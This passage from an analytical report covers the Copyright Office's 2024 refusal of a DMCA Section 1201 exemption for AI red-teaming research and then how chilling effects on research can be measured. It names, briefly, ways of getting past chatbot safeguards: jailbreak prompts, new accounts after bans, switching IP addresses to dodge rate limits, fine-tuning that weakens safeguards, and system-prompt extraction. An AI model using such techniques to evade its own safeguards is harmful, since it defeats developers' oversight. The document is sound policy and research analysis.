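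Proponents have the burden of proving that the ban more likely than not harms lawful uses of a particular class of works, or will do so within the next three years. They must also show that they could have gained lawful access to the works if the ban didn't exist. Researchers who prove that they lost a project can therefore still fail if they would have lost it without the ban.

### The arguments for and against

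Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models but submitted no opening comment and didn't take part in the hearing, so the case depended on supporters. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy asked the Office to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. In March 2024 they were joined by the Joint Academic Researchers, a group that included Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman.

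The supporters said researchers often had to get around three kinds of barrier: accounts that companies could revoke, limits on how fast a user could send prompts, and safeguards that blocked certain prompts or answers. They also said some researchers had declined to do the work because they feared losing their accounts or facing legal claims.

The opponents were the app industry association ACT, the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group called Joint Creators II. They argued that the proposal was so broad it might cover disc players with AI features, and that policymakers should settle the rules for such a new technology elsewhere. They also said that the supporters had not identified any lock that Section 1201 protects, and that contracts were the real obstacle. The representative of Joint Creators II told the April hearing that "the Office can't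 immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

No AI developer objected under its own name. This fits the Register's later finding of no sign that AI platforms had relied on Section 1201 to deter this kind of research.

Several officials supported the researchers. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that good-faith research into harmful outputs should be exempt, as security research is, and that the existing security exemption might not cover it. Senator Mark Warner asked the Office to consider widening that exemption to include bias and other harmful outputs. NTIA also supported an exemption in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), but it doubted that Section 1201 applied to several of the barriers. It asked the Office, if it agreed, to say explicitly that the section did not apply to them,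 because the uncertainty itself burdened research.

### Examples of research that suffered

The supporters' most specific example was *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a chatbot past its safeguards. *Masterkey* left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. The team did test Ernie on a small scale, limited by rate limits and the risk of suspension. Researchers rarely publish what they decided not to do and why, so this is better evidence than a general statement that researchers are afraid.

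The Register accepted the paper as some evidence that account controls and rate limits harm research. But the team did not write that they would have bypassed Baidu's controls if the law had allowed it, or that the law worried them.

She took a similar view of Midjourney's bans on Reid Southen. After the first bans, Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, though Midjourney banned those too. The Register noted that the safe harbor paper cited no support for its claim that suspensions cost hundreds of dollars, and did not compare this with a typical research budget. That was a fair criticism of the record, but a few hundred dollars could easily stop someone with no research budget.

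The supporters had also submitted the open letter with more than 350 signatures. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers argued in *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum on their August meeting with the Office, that so many signatures showed "broad marketplace concern" and a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The Register didn't mention the letter when discussing adverse effects.

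The Register did examine the safe harbor paper, but found no specific example of research dropped because of Section 1201. The paper noted that security researchers had once requested an exemption, that OpenAI, during a lawsuit, had accused the New York Times of hacking, and that someone had petitioned for an exemption for research into AI bias. That petition was apparently Weiss's own, so the supporters were in effect using the request as evidence that the exemption was needed. The Register wrote that filing a petition can't be evidence of harm.

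She also cited several studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard that outside researchers had completed without apparent trouble. The *Masterkey* team had tested four chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting an incident. These studies show that such research was possible, but not how many people had decided against doing it.

The record therefore contained two concrete cases of harm, and in both of them the penalty was the loss of an account.

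### Whether Section 1201 was the cause

The Register concluded that the companies' terms of service, and how the companies enforced them, were restricting the research. A company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend users, limit their prompts or change the model during a study, regardless of Section 1201.

She based this conclusion partly on the supporters' own statements. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". The safe harbor paper had said that legal protection would not prevent suspensions, which suggested that the only protection the Office could offer would make little difference.

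The academics had also said that legal risk compounds the effect of a possible ban, and this could be true even if bans are the larger problem. In the inequality set out earlier, *B* is the benefit of a project to the researcher. Let *D* be the expected cost that Section 1201 adds, and *R* the total of all other costs, including the risk of a ban. Section 1201 makes the difference between going ahead and giving up only if

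*R* < *B* ≤ *R* + *D*

In the earlier invented example, the researcher's benefit was 10 and her costs were 11, including 4 for the risk of a ban. Suppose Section 1201 accounts for 2 of the 11. An exemption would then reduce her costs to 9, and she would go ahead with the project, even though the risk of a ban is twice as large a cost as Section 1201. If her costs apart from Section 1201 were 12, she would drop the project with or without an exemption.

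So evidence that bans alone deter some researchers doesn't rule out that Section 1201 deters others. But the Register also doubted that anyone could bring a viable Section 1201 claim over this research. If she was right, *D* should be close to zero for a well-informed researcher, and it would matter for very few projects.

NTIA disagreed with the Register about the effect on researchers. According to her summary of its advice, the agency accepted the academics' statements that Section 1201 chilled their work independently of any ban. It also argued that a user agreement didn't defeat their case, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201. The Register answered that the statements were vague and unsupported by specific examples. NTIA's point about how separate risks add up was sound, but the record contained almost nothing to apply it to.

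A researcher may also overestimate *D*. Someone who drops a study because they wrongly believe that a jailbreak prompt violates Section 1201 has still been deterred. The Register wanted either an objective basis for fearing liability or evidence of harm, and a mistaken belief could at most provide evidence of harm.

Better evidence might come from projects where other risks were small. If a developer had promised not to ban a team or sue it for breach of contract, and the team's lawyer still advised against the study because of Section 1201, it would be hard to blame anything else for deterring the team. A dated memo from the lawyer would be more convincing than the team's later recollection. Interviews with security researchers suggest that such cases may be uncommon in AI research, since participants named contract law as a risk far more often than Section 1201.

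### Techniques that probably don't violate Section 1201

Section 1201 covers a technical measure only if people ordinarily need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a work. A password system is the standard example. Circumvention means getting past such a measure, for instance by decrypting, bypassing or disabling it. The Register applied these definitions to each technique the supporters had described.

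| Technique | Why it probably falls outside Section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Most district courts that have considered the question say that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission |
| Spacing out requests to avoid a rate limit | This is closer to obeying the limit than bypassing it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it |
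| Switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | The limit does not appear to control access to a work |
| Writing jailbreak prompts | The system appears to process them like any other prompt, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through the safeguards anyway |
| Weakening safeguards by training a model further | Harmless extra training can weaken them by accident, so they are unlikely to be an effective control |

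Breaking into a login system through a back door could still violate the law. The Register also stressed that she was not endorsing the conduct in the table. A researcher who opens an account under a false name after a ban still breaks the terms of service, and may face the fraud problem described earlier.

NTIA agreed about new accounts and rate limits, but not about every jailbreak. It thought Section 1201 would apply if a researcher used a jailbreak prompt to extract the system prompt (the hidden instructions that guide a chatbot's behaviour) from a model trained not to reveal it. A researcher testing for hate speech in a minor language can therefore be fairly confident that Section 1201 doesn't apply, but one trying to extract a system prompt has more reason for doubt.

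Supporters of the exemption were pleased with this part of the decision. At the August meeting, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers had said they would welcome an explicit statement if the Office thought the law didn't cover the barriers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reason for the refusal "actually good news" and listed jailbreak prompts and new accounts among the techniques that don't violate Section 1201. Alger (2024) made the same point in a security trade magazine article, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*.

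Both articles state the point more firmly than the Register did. She wrote that violations were "unlikely" on the evidence before her, which she described as thin in places. She also relied partly on district court decisions that other courts could reject. A company could still sue and argue that she was wrong, but a written statement from the Copyright Office should make it easier for a researcher to persuade a cautious university lawyer.

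### What the exemption would have changed

The Librarian followed the Register's advice in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), which took effect on 28 October. AI evaluators probably lost little, because the Hacking Policy Council's draft exemption would not have covered most of them. Like the security exemption, it would have required a company's permission for tests on the company's servers. Researchers were asking for help because companies had not authorised their tests.

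NTIA noticed this problem and recommended removing the condition. The Register said she would have significant reservations about an exemption meant mainly for use on other people's servers. She noted that heavy testing costs the company running the model money and might affect its ability to offer free or cheap services.

Even without the condition, the exemption would have left the terms of service in force, as its supporters acknowledged. The draft also stated that researchers could still be liable under other laws, including the CFAA.

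The Register also saw a risk that exempting research that Section 1201 probably didn't forbid would lead people to conclude that similar activities without an exemption were illegal. This is a reasonable concern, since many of the techniques in the table are also useful outside research. But an exemption would have given researchers a formal defence for three years, instead of only a good argument based on the Register's interpretation.

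### Why security researchers had succeeded in 2015

Security researchers had won their own exemption nine years earlier, even though the Business Software Alliance complained about the lack of evidence. The exemption can't have depended on the San Diego survey, which didn't appear until 2017.

The AI researchers cited the 2015 decision as a precedent. In their memorandum, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers pointed out that the Office had not required lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters as proof of harm in any earlier proceeding on related exemptions. The Register agreed that proponents don't necessarily need such examples, but she gave more weight to their absence in 2024 because she doubted that the law applied to the research at all. She also said that the security researchers had done a different type of research and presented a different record.

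If a researcher buys a car and wants to examine its locked software, the manufacturer can't stop her by closing an account. She may have the skill to break the lock, and Section 1201's ban on doing so may be the main thing stopping her. An official can infer from this that the law affects research without knowing how many people it has deterred. With a chatbot, however, the company controls the server and can refuse her access.

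Security researchers could also name cases in which Section 1201 had affected a particular finding. Felten and Halderman's account of the Sony BMG case, for example, identified the product, the delay and the people at risk. The AI researchers had comparable detail about account bans, but not about the effects of Section 1201.

The two decisions are therefore a poor guide to which group was more afraid. The security researchers won with little evidence of deterrence because the law clearly restricted their work. The AI researchers might have lost even with a good survey if it had shown that they mainly feared account bans.

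### The proceeding now under way

The Register encouraged the AI researchers to return if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their work, and suggested that Congress might want to act. The next proceeding opened in June 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October the Office grouped the proposals for new, expanded or contested exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit opening evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027 to respond.

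Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that there were 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. None of the classes Gayed names, which include captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, concerns testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, although Gayed doesn't list all ten classes. The Office intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption in its current form. It also stated that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining lets researchers bypass locks when compiling data to train AI models, but that exemption doesn't help someone who wants to test a company's chatbot.

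If none of the ten classes covers AI evaluation, researchers will probably have to wait for the exemptions that begin in October 2030. They may have decided another petition isn't worth the effort, because the Office has already told them that Section 1201 probably doesn't apply and that it can't protect their accounts.

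## How well self-reports measure deterrence

Much of the evidence that the AI researchers gave the Copyright Office, and most of the evidence on deterrence in security research, consists of self-reports, which are people's statements about their own fears, reasons or conduct. The legal scholar Daniel Solove wrote in 2007 that taking such statements at face value "would allow anyone claiming a chilling effect to establish one", but that firmer proof is often impossible to produce (quoted in Penney, 2016, *Chilling Effects*). Self-reports are easier to use if readers know whether each kind of error overstates or understates deterrence.

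### Errors and their directions

People with a grievance are more likely to answer surveys, which pushes the estimates up. The effect is probably strongest when the invitation names the grievance. Doe and Whittaker asked readers to pass on their form to help show "how widespread some problems may be", and were somewhat surprised that 23% of respondents had never received a threat. So some people without a grievance took part, but nobody knows how many others saw the form and ignored it.

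Surveys also miss people who have left the field, which lowers their estimates of deterrence. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues collected names from mailing-list archives no older than 2014, so their survey was unlikely to reach someone who had given up in 2010. Suppose that for every 110 active researchers, ten others had left because of legal fear. Adding those ten to the 42 or so respondents who had avoided studying a target would raise the share from 38% to 43%. The estimate of lost research would rise by more, because people who leave give up all their later work.

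Support for legal reform can also push the estimates up, as in the CyberUp surveys. Someone who dropped a project for several reasons can, without lying, name only the one that helps the case for reform. The 38% figure in the San Diego survey is somewhat less prone to this error because respondents gave those answers before they reached the direct questions about lawsuits and threats.

Even on an anonymous form, other respondents may not admit that they are stockpiling vulnerabilities, have opened an account under a false name or hope to work for the vendor. Surveys probably undercount these cases.

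Faulty memory can make self-reports understate or overstate deterrence. Researchers may forget a small change they made to a project years ago, but they may also blame a lawyer's letter for ending a project that was already failing. Doe and Whittaker asked people who had received legal threats to rate how concerned they had been. Those who gave low scores tended to have left their work unchanged, while some of those who gave high scores had changed their work and others hadn't. Worry may well lead people to retract, but respondents gave their scores afterwards, and someone who retracted may remember being more worried than they were.

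Surveys can also overstate what legal reform would achieve when researchers have more than one reason for dropping a project. If a researcher stops both because the licence forbids testing and because the equipment costs too much, she can truthfully say that legal concerns stopped her, but changing the law wouldn't bring the project back. The Copyright Office refused the AI exemption partly because it saw the same gap between reported fears and the effect of one law.

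Questions about whether something has "ever" happened hide how often it happened. If a researcher considers *n* targets over a career and legal concerns rule out each one with probability *d*, the chance that she has ever left a target unstudied is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If each researcher considers 24 targets and has a 2% chance of avoiding each one, 38% of researchers will avoid at least one target. This matches the San Diego figure, although only 2% of the possible studies are lost. The survey would also have found 38% if that share of researchers had avoided half of their targets and everyone else had avoided none, but then 19% of the studies would be lost. In both cases, reading the 38% as the share of research that legal risk prevents would overstate the loss.

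Repeated threats caused a similar problem for Doe and Whittaker's survey. Of the respondents who had received legal threats, 42% had received at least three, and some may have given in to one company and resisted another. The two journalists suggest that a future survey should let people describe each incident separately.

Surveys about legal action probably understate the total deterrence that AI evaluators face, because they capture little about account bans. An evaluator who dropped a study to protect her account could truthfully have told the San Diego team that she had never feared legal action. A ban would also be hard to work around. She couldn't study what other users have generated instead because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, chatbots' outputs are not public in the way that many social media posts are.

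### What 110 answers reveal about 1,369 people

Some of these errors are impossible to quantify, but simple arithmetic puts limits on the effect of non-response in the San Diego survey. The team invited 1,369 people and got usable answers from 110, of whom about 42 had left a target unstudied. Nobody knows what the other 1,259 would have answered. If none of them had ever left a target unstudied, the share among everyone invited would be

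42 / 1,369 ≈ 3%

If all of them had, it would be

(42 + 1,259) / 1,369 ≈ 95%

The usual margin of error for 110 answers is much smaller, about nine percentage points either way. But it covers only chance variation in a random sample, and is calculated as if the people who answered were no different from those who didn't.

The true share is probably well inside the range from 3% to 95%, because either extreme would require people to have responded to the survey in very strange ways. The table shows the response rate each group would need to produce the survey's results. "Affected" means having left a target unstudied because of legal concerns.

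| True share affected among all 1,369 | Affected people who answered | Unaffected people who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 38% | 8% | 8% |
| 55% | 6% | 11% |
| 95% | 3% | 100% |

The true share of affected people could be 3% only if every one of them answered an email that 95% of the others ignored. The invitation didn't mention the law, so it gave affected people no obvious reason to respond at a much higher rate. Most people who ignored it were presumably busy or took it for spam.

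The middle rows are more plausible. Affected people might have been two and a half times as likely to answer as unaffected people, because an invitation to describe the challenges of their work appealed to those who had faced some. In that case, the true share is about 20%. They might also have been half as likely to answer, because people who worry about lawsuits are wary of strangers asking about their work. In that case, the true share is about 55%. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, since the same 110 answers fit every row of the table.

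The possible range is much narrower for people who started the survey. Of the 139 who said they studied vulnerabilities, 29 gave no usable answers after that. Depending on what those 29 would have said, between 30% and 51% of the 139 had left a target unstudied. This range describes only people who chose to open the survey.

A team could narrow the wider range by following up with some of the people who didn't reply. Suppose it picked 100 of the 1,259 at random, offered to pay them and got answers from 60, of whom 20 had left a target unstudied. Ignoring the sampling error from using only 100 people, the share among all 1,259 would then be between 20% and 60%, and the share among everyone invited would be between about 21% and 58%, which is less than half as wide as the original range.

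### Schauer, Kendrick and Penney

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether anyone can measure chilling effects. The idea grew out of US free speech cases in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court worried that vague or harsh laws would frighten people out of saying things they had a right to say. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) set out the standard theory, which *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) explains in detail.

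Schauer argues that chilling effects come from fear combined with uncertainty. Courts make mistakes, so they might rule against someone whose conduct is lawful. A rational person weighs that risk and the cost of a legal defence against the value of speaking, and sometimes stays silent. Schauer's concern was that the law deters lawful conduct along with the unlawful conduct it is meant to deter. The inequality set out earlier follows the same reasoning.

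Schauer conceded that the theory's assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Vincent Blasi, another legal scholar, complained in 1985 of "crude behavioral speculation".

The most thorough criticism came from Kendrick (2013), in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect*. In several areas of US law, whether a statement is protected depends on the speaker's state of mind. Courts justify this by saying that people would hesitate to make true statements if they were liable for every false and damaging one. Kendrick replied that this involves guessing what people would have said under a different law and how much more they would say under the proposed remedy. She reviewed the evidence, including lawsuit data, interviews, surveys and economic models, and called the empirical basis for such claims "weak" and "flimsy".

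Kendrick objected to using chilling effects as the only reason for choosing one precise legal rule over another. She didn't deny that they exist, and thought it would be wrong to dismiss them just because they are hard to measure. Her objection also applies to the debate over AI research. The surveys and interviews make it hard to deny that legal risk deters some people. But they can't show whether a promise not to sue would bring back more research than a promise not to close accounts, which is the kind of choice companies and legislators have to make.

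Penney has responded with a 2016 study of what people did, instead of what they said they feared, and a 2022 article that accepts much of the criticism of Schauer but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that people often don't know the law, and that a large body of experiments shows they don't weigh costs and benefits as Schauer assumed. One review of research on criminal punishment found that deterrence had "modest to negligible" effects. Penney therefore thinks social conformity explains chilling effects better than fear of punishment does. In his view, people who are unsure what is allowed follow what others consider acceptable, which leads to more conventional behaviour as well as more silence.

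The evidence on criminal punishment may not apply well to security researchers, many of whom know that the law could affect their work and some of whom hire lawyers. Awareness of legal risk clearly mattered in *Online chilling effects in England and Wales*, which surveyed journalists and online writers about libel. Some seemed unaffected because they didn't know the risks, while others censored themselves excessively. Schauer's account fits the second group better.

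Conformity helps explain some of the findings about researchers. Longpre and colleagues describe people who wait for someone else to go first and then copy them. The San Diego respondents who never feared legal action but still left a target unstudied may likewise have picked up a view among colleagues that certain products were best left alone.

The two theories also predict different responses to a safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue. Under Schauer's theory, researchers should return soon after they read and believe the promise, whereas under Penney's, most will wait until they see respected colleagues testing the product without trouble. The speed of the recovery would therefore be evidence about which theory is right. A company that wanted more testing might need to publicise the first few studies as well as its promise.

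### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney studied whether the news made people avoid reading about terrorism. He took a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and found 48 matching articles on the English Wikipedia, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled about 81 million.

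Average monthly views were 19% lower after the leaks than before. That comparison could be misleading if traffic was already falling, so Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits separate trends to the months before and after an event. His model was

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *t* + *β*₂ × *A* + *β*₃ × *m* + error

Here *Y* is the number of views in a month, *t* is the number of months since the study period began, *A* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *m* is the number of months since the leaks. *β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ is the original trend. *β*₂ measures the jump or drop in June 2013, and *β*₃ measures how much the trend changed afterwards.

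Penney ran the same analysis on articles he expected to raise fewer privacy concerns, some about domestic security agencies and others about infrastructure such as bridges and power lines.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | Over 30% | No significant change |
| 47 terrorism articles, without "Hamas" | 24% | Turned from growth to decline |
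| 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% | Turned from growth to decline |
| Domestic security, without two outliers | 19%, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure | 2%, not significant | No significant change |
| The whole English Wikipedia | 15% | No significant change |

The sudden drop appears in every version of the terrorism results, but the lasting decline appears only when Penney excludes the article on Hamas, one of 48. Page views for that article soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Penney had a good reason to exclude it, because a surge near the end of the study period could easily hide a decline. Still, the lasting decline is a less secure finding than the sudden drop because it depends on that exclusion.

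Penney also acknowledged that a fall in Wikipedia's overall traffic could account for as much as 15 points of the 24-point drop, leaving about 10. That is still larger than the 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms that Marthews and Tucker found in an earlier study.

The comparison with the security articles is less clear. Their 19% drop was not statistically significant, but that does not prove they differed from the terrorism articles, whose drop was significant. A direct test of the difference would be more convincing. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the drop shrank to 7% for the security articles but stayed at 25% for the 30 terrorism articles, which considerably strengthens the case that the two groups differed.

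*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's care but pointed out that he had counted only desktop views, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That move could explain the decline in desktop views of the terrorism articles, and Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole can't rule it out because they covered all platforms. The security and infrastructure articles are a better check if Penney counted their views in the same way, and they showed no similar change in trend. A gradual move to phones also can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month.

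An article republished by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that the news about surveillance may simply have distracted people from terrorism. This explanation is harder to rule out. The same news may also have increased interest in security agencies, which would make articles about them a poor comparison. Page views don't show why people read an article, so a study of behaviour can have as much trouble identifying motives as a survey does.

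Penney asked a separate group of 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is slightly below the middle of the scale, though Penney took it as a sign that people might avoid the topics. Penney also cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online did not dampen people's behaviour.

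The traffic data are good evidence that people read less about terrorism after the leaks and reasonable evidence that surveillance was one cause. They also address part of Kendrick's criticism by showing that researchers can sometimes look for a chilling effect without relying on people's accounts of their fears. But Penney had a public record of how often people read each article. The closest equivalent for AI evaluation would be a record of the prompts evaluators send, which only the AI companies have.

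### Legal fear and the price of data on X

Legal risk can be hard to separate from other obstacles, as it was on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. For years, researchers had collected posts cheaply or free through the platform's application programming interface (API), which lets software request data. In February 2023, X put the API behind a paywall. In July, it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of X, accusing it of improperly accessing data and making false claims.

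That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers for Reuters and found that more than 100 projects had stopped or changed, according to Silicon UK's *Study: More Than 100 Research Projects Affected By X Changes*. Dang, who reported the results for Reuters, wrote that 104 respondents (62%) were concerned about legal action over their findings or their use of data. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* gives the share as "about half" and describes these researchers as increasingly worried. Reuters and Columbia Journalism Review may have been describing answers to different questions.

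Both Silicon UK and Columbia Journalism Review attribute the 100 or more lost projects to the new limits on access, so these figures don't show that fear of lawsuits ended them. The 104 are people, not projects. In the spring, before X sued anyone, the coalition said in a letter published by Nieman Lab that researchers had listed over 250 projects that the end of free and cheap access would put at risk. The new packages for large users cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. A university team that can't pay that much will lose its project even if it has no fear of being sued.

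The list of 250 projects was a forecast by people campaigning against the price, so some of those projects may have survived. It still shows that researchers expected to lose many projects because of the price, which was unrelated to the lawsuit.

Price and legal risk can also combine to stop a project. A team that can't afford the API might give up because the alternative, scraping (collecting public posts with its own software), could lead to the kind of lawsuit X had just filed. Either a lower price or legal protection for scraping would have saved the project. It therefore makes little sense to divide the loss between price and legal risk, even though a survey form may require the researcher to choose one.

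Account bans are a third possible cause. Around the time the results appeared, Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, said he was suing X for closing his account. He had published research that he said showed widespread far-right influence on the platform.

Studying researchers who had downloaded their data before the paywall could isolate legal fear, because the price increase couldn't stop them from analysing it. If they also became less likely to publish after July 2023, the lawsuit would be a more plausible reason. Similarly, if AI evaluators who receive free credits still avoid sensitive topics, money is unlikely to be the explanation.

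### Better ways to measure deterrence in AI research

A survey can protect people who have something to hide by concealing their individual answers. In a method called randomised response, each evaluator privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Have you withheld a finding because you feared losing your account?" Anyone who rolls a one must answer yes, anyone who rolls a six must answer no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A yes then reveals little about any one person, but the team can still estimate the true share. If *y* is the share of people who answer yes, the estimate is

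(*y* − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 40% answer yes, for example, the true share is about 35%.

The die adds so much noise that the survey in this example would need about 2.4 times as many people to be as precise as one that asked the question directly. That is a serious problem in a small field. The questionnaire for red teamers suggested earlier might get about 31 answers, which would give a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way if it used the die. Concealment also doesn't correct for selection bias, poor memory or respondents who exaggerate to support reform. The method would be most useful in a large survey about conduct that evaluators are reluctant to admit, such as opening a second account after a ban.

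Randomised scenarios are better suited to separating one cause from another. Each evaluator reads a description of a possible study and says whether they would run it. The researchers vary details at random, such as whether the company has promised not to sue, whether it has promised not to close accounts, and whether the prompts are free. Because chance decides who reads which version, any large difference in the answers is probably due to the details that changed. With invented numbers, the share of evaluators willing to run a hate-speech test might look like this:

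| | No promise about bans | Promise not to ban |
|---|---|---|
| No promise about lawsuits | 40% | 55% |
| Promise not to sue | 45% | 75% |

Here, a promise not to sue adds five points alone and a promise not to ban adds 15, but the two together add 35. A result like this would support the argument by Longpre and colleagues that researchers need both. It would also address Kendrick's complaint that evidence of a chilling effect rarely helps anyone choose a remedy.

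A survey would need about 170 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 55%. Showing each person several scenarios would reduce that number but make the survey's purpose easier to guess. People may also be braver in a survey than when their own account is at risk.

None of the six surveys of security researchers described earlier varied scenarios at random or used a die to conceal individual answers. But Gamero-Garrido and colleagues randomly assigned companies to researchers in their field test, so randomisation is practical in this area, at least when the subjects are companies.

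A third option is to compare research before and after a company changes its terms, using a second company as a check. Suppose company A promises not to ban good-faith researchers, and independent studies of its models rise from 40 a year to 70. Over the same period, studies of company B's models rise from 40 to 60 without any such promise. The estimated effect of the promise is

(70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10

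A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 30 extra studies to the promise, although 20 of them probably reflect growing interest in AI. The estimate is reliable only if the two companies would otherwise have seen the same increase in studies. A popular new model from company A, or a price cut in the same month, would make the comparison misleading.

Penney's Wikipedia study missed readers who had moved to phones, and a study of AI evaluators could miss people who reach a model through a cloud provider instead of the developer's own service. One large project could also distort the results, as the Hamas article did in Penney's data. Papers appear months after the work, so researchers should record the date each team tested the model rather than the publication date.

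A count of published studies misses dropped projects. To find them, a research team could ask a group of evaluators every three months what they plan to test, and later ask what became of each plan. If the team recorded people's reasons within weeks, the answers would depend less on memory, and the team could count dropped plans instead of asking people whether they had ever dropped one. The team could also keep contacting people who left the field. The evaluators would need to trust the team, because they would not want a company to see a list of planned tests that break its terms.

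## Whether unpublished findings are a meaningful loss

Even an exact count of dropped projects would not show how much the public had lost. Many of those projects would have turned up nothing new, and other people would have reported some of the flaws that the rest would have found. An estimate has to multiply several quantities:

*L* = *N* × *y* × (1 − *r*) × (*v* − *h*)

Here *N* is the number of projects stopped by fear, *y* is the chance that a project leads to a new finding, and *r* is the share of those findings that others would make and report within a year. The average value of a finding is *v*, and the average harm from publishing one is *h*. Findings that others report within the year are only delayed, so they add a smaller loss.

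Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear stops 100 projects and that 30% of them would have led to a new finding, which makes 30 findings. If others report 60% of these within a year, 18 are late and 12 are lost, at least for that year. If a finding is worth 10, publication does harm of 1 and a delay costs 2, the total loss is

12 × (10 − 1) + 18 × 2 = 144

Counting all 30 findings at full value would have given 300, about twice as much.

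Findings may vary widely in value. For example, the average is still 10 if one finding in ten is serious and worth 55 and the others are worth 5 each. Some evaluators say they chose milder topics, which suggests that fear mainly deters work on serious ones. If so, the loss grows quickly. The table leaves out delays and harm from publication.

| Where deterrence falls | Serious share of findings | Others report within a year | Findings lost | Value lost |
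|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all topics | 10% | 60% | 12 | 120 |
| Mainly on serious topics | 50% | 60% | 12 | 360 |
| Mainly on serious topics, which others also miss more often | 50% | 40% | 18 | 540 |

Evidence from conventional security gives the last row some support. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives figures from Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes. In Bugcrowd's most severe category, 16.9% of flaws were reported by more than one person, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories.

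The evidence for *N* and *y* is poor. Almost none of the surveys measured how many projects each researcher had dropped, so they can't provide an estimate of *N*. It is hard to estimate *y* from published papers because teams seldom write up failed attacks. The evidence for *r* is much better, at least for software.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a flaw that others have already found. The two main studies of it, both published in 2017, estimated different rates.

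In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart studied data from a private research group they call BUSBY. The data covered more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to attack a system, from 2002 to 2016. They calculated what share of the group's stock of secret flaws outsiders discovered and disclosed in a given period. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days. When they treated all 14 years as a single period, the share was 40%.

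Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, with rates ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

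The studies' results differ partly because they compared different groups. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two finders, while Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, looked for matches between one group's secret vulnerabilities and publicly known ones. That group, BUSBY, wanted flaws that would be useful in attacks, and about 60% of its stock affected closed-source software, mostly from Microsoft. Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The RAND sample was also small, with reliable dates for only 127 exploits.

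A finding that a frightened researcher keeps secret is more like one of BUSBY's, since the public has to learn of it from someone else. But the 5.76% is probably too low for new findings, because the stock included flaws that had already stayed secret for years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months. At a steady rate, about 17% would have become public in the first year, which is close to the rates in the other study. RAND counts flaws disclosed by their finders as publicly known, so the share that outsiders discovered may be lower.

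The rediscovery rates in *Taking Stock* are probably too low as well. People have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has released a fix, so the records miss later rediscoveries. They also miss some made before the fix. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

The table applies these rates to the 30 findings in the example.

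| Source of the rate | Others report within a year | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, median year | 5.76% | 2 | 28 |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 3 | 27 |
| RAND, new exploits at a steady rate | 17% | 5 | 25 |
| Android | 21.9% | 7 | 23 |
| Invented example | 60% | 18 | 12 |

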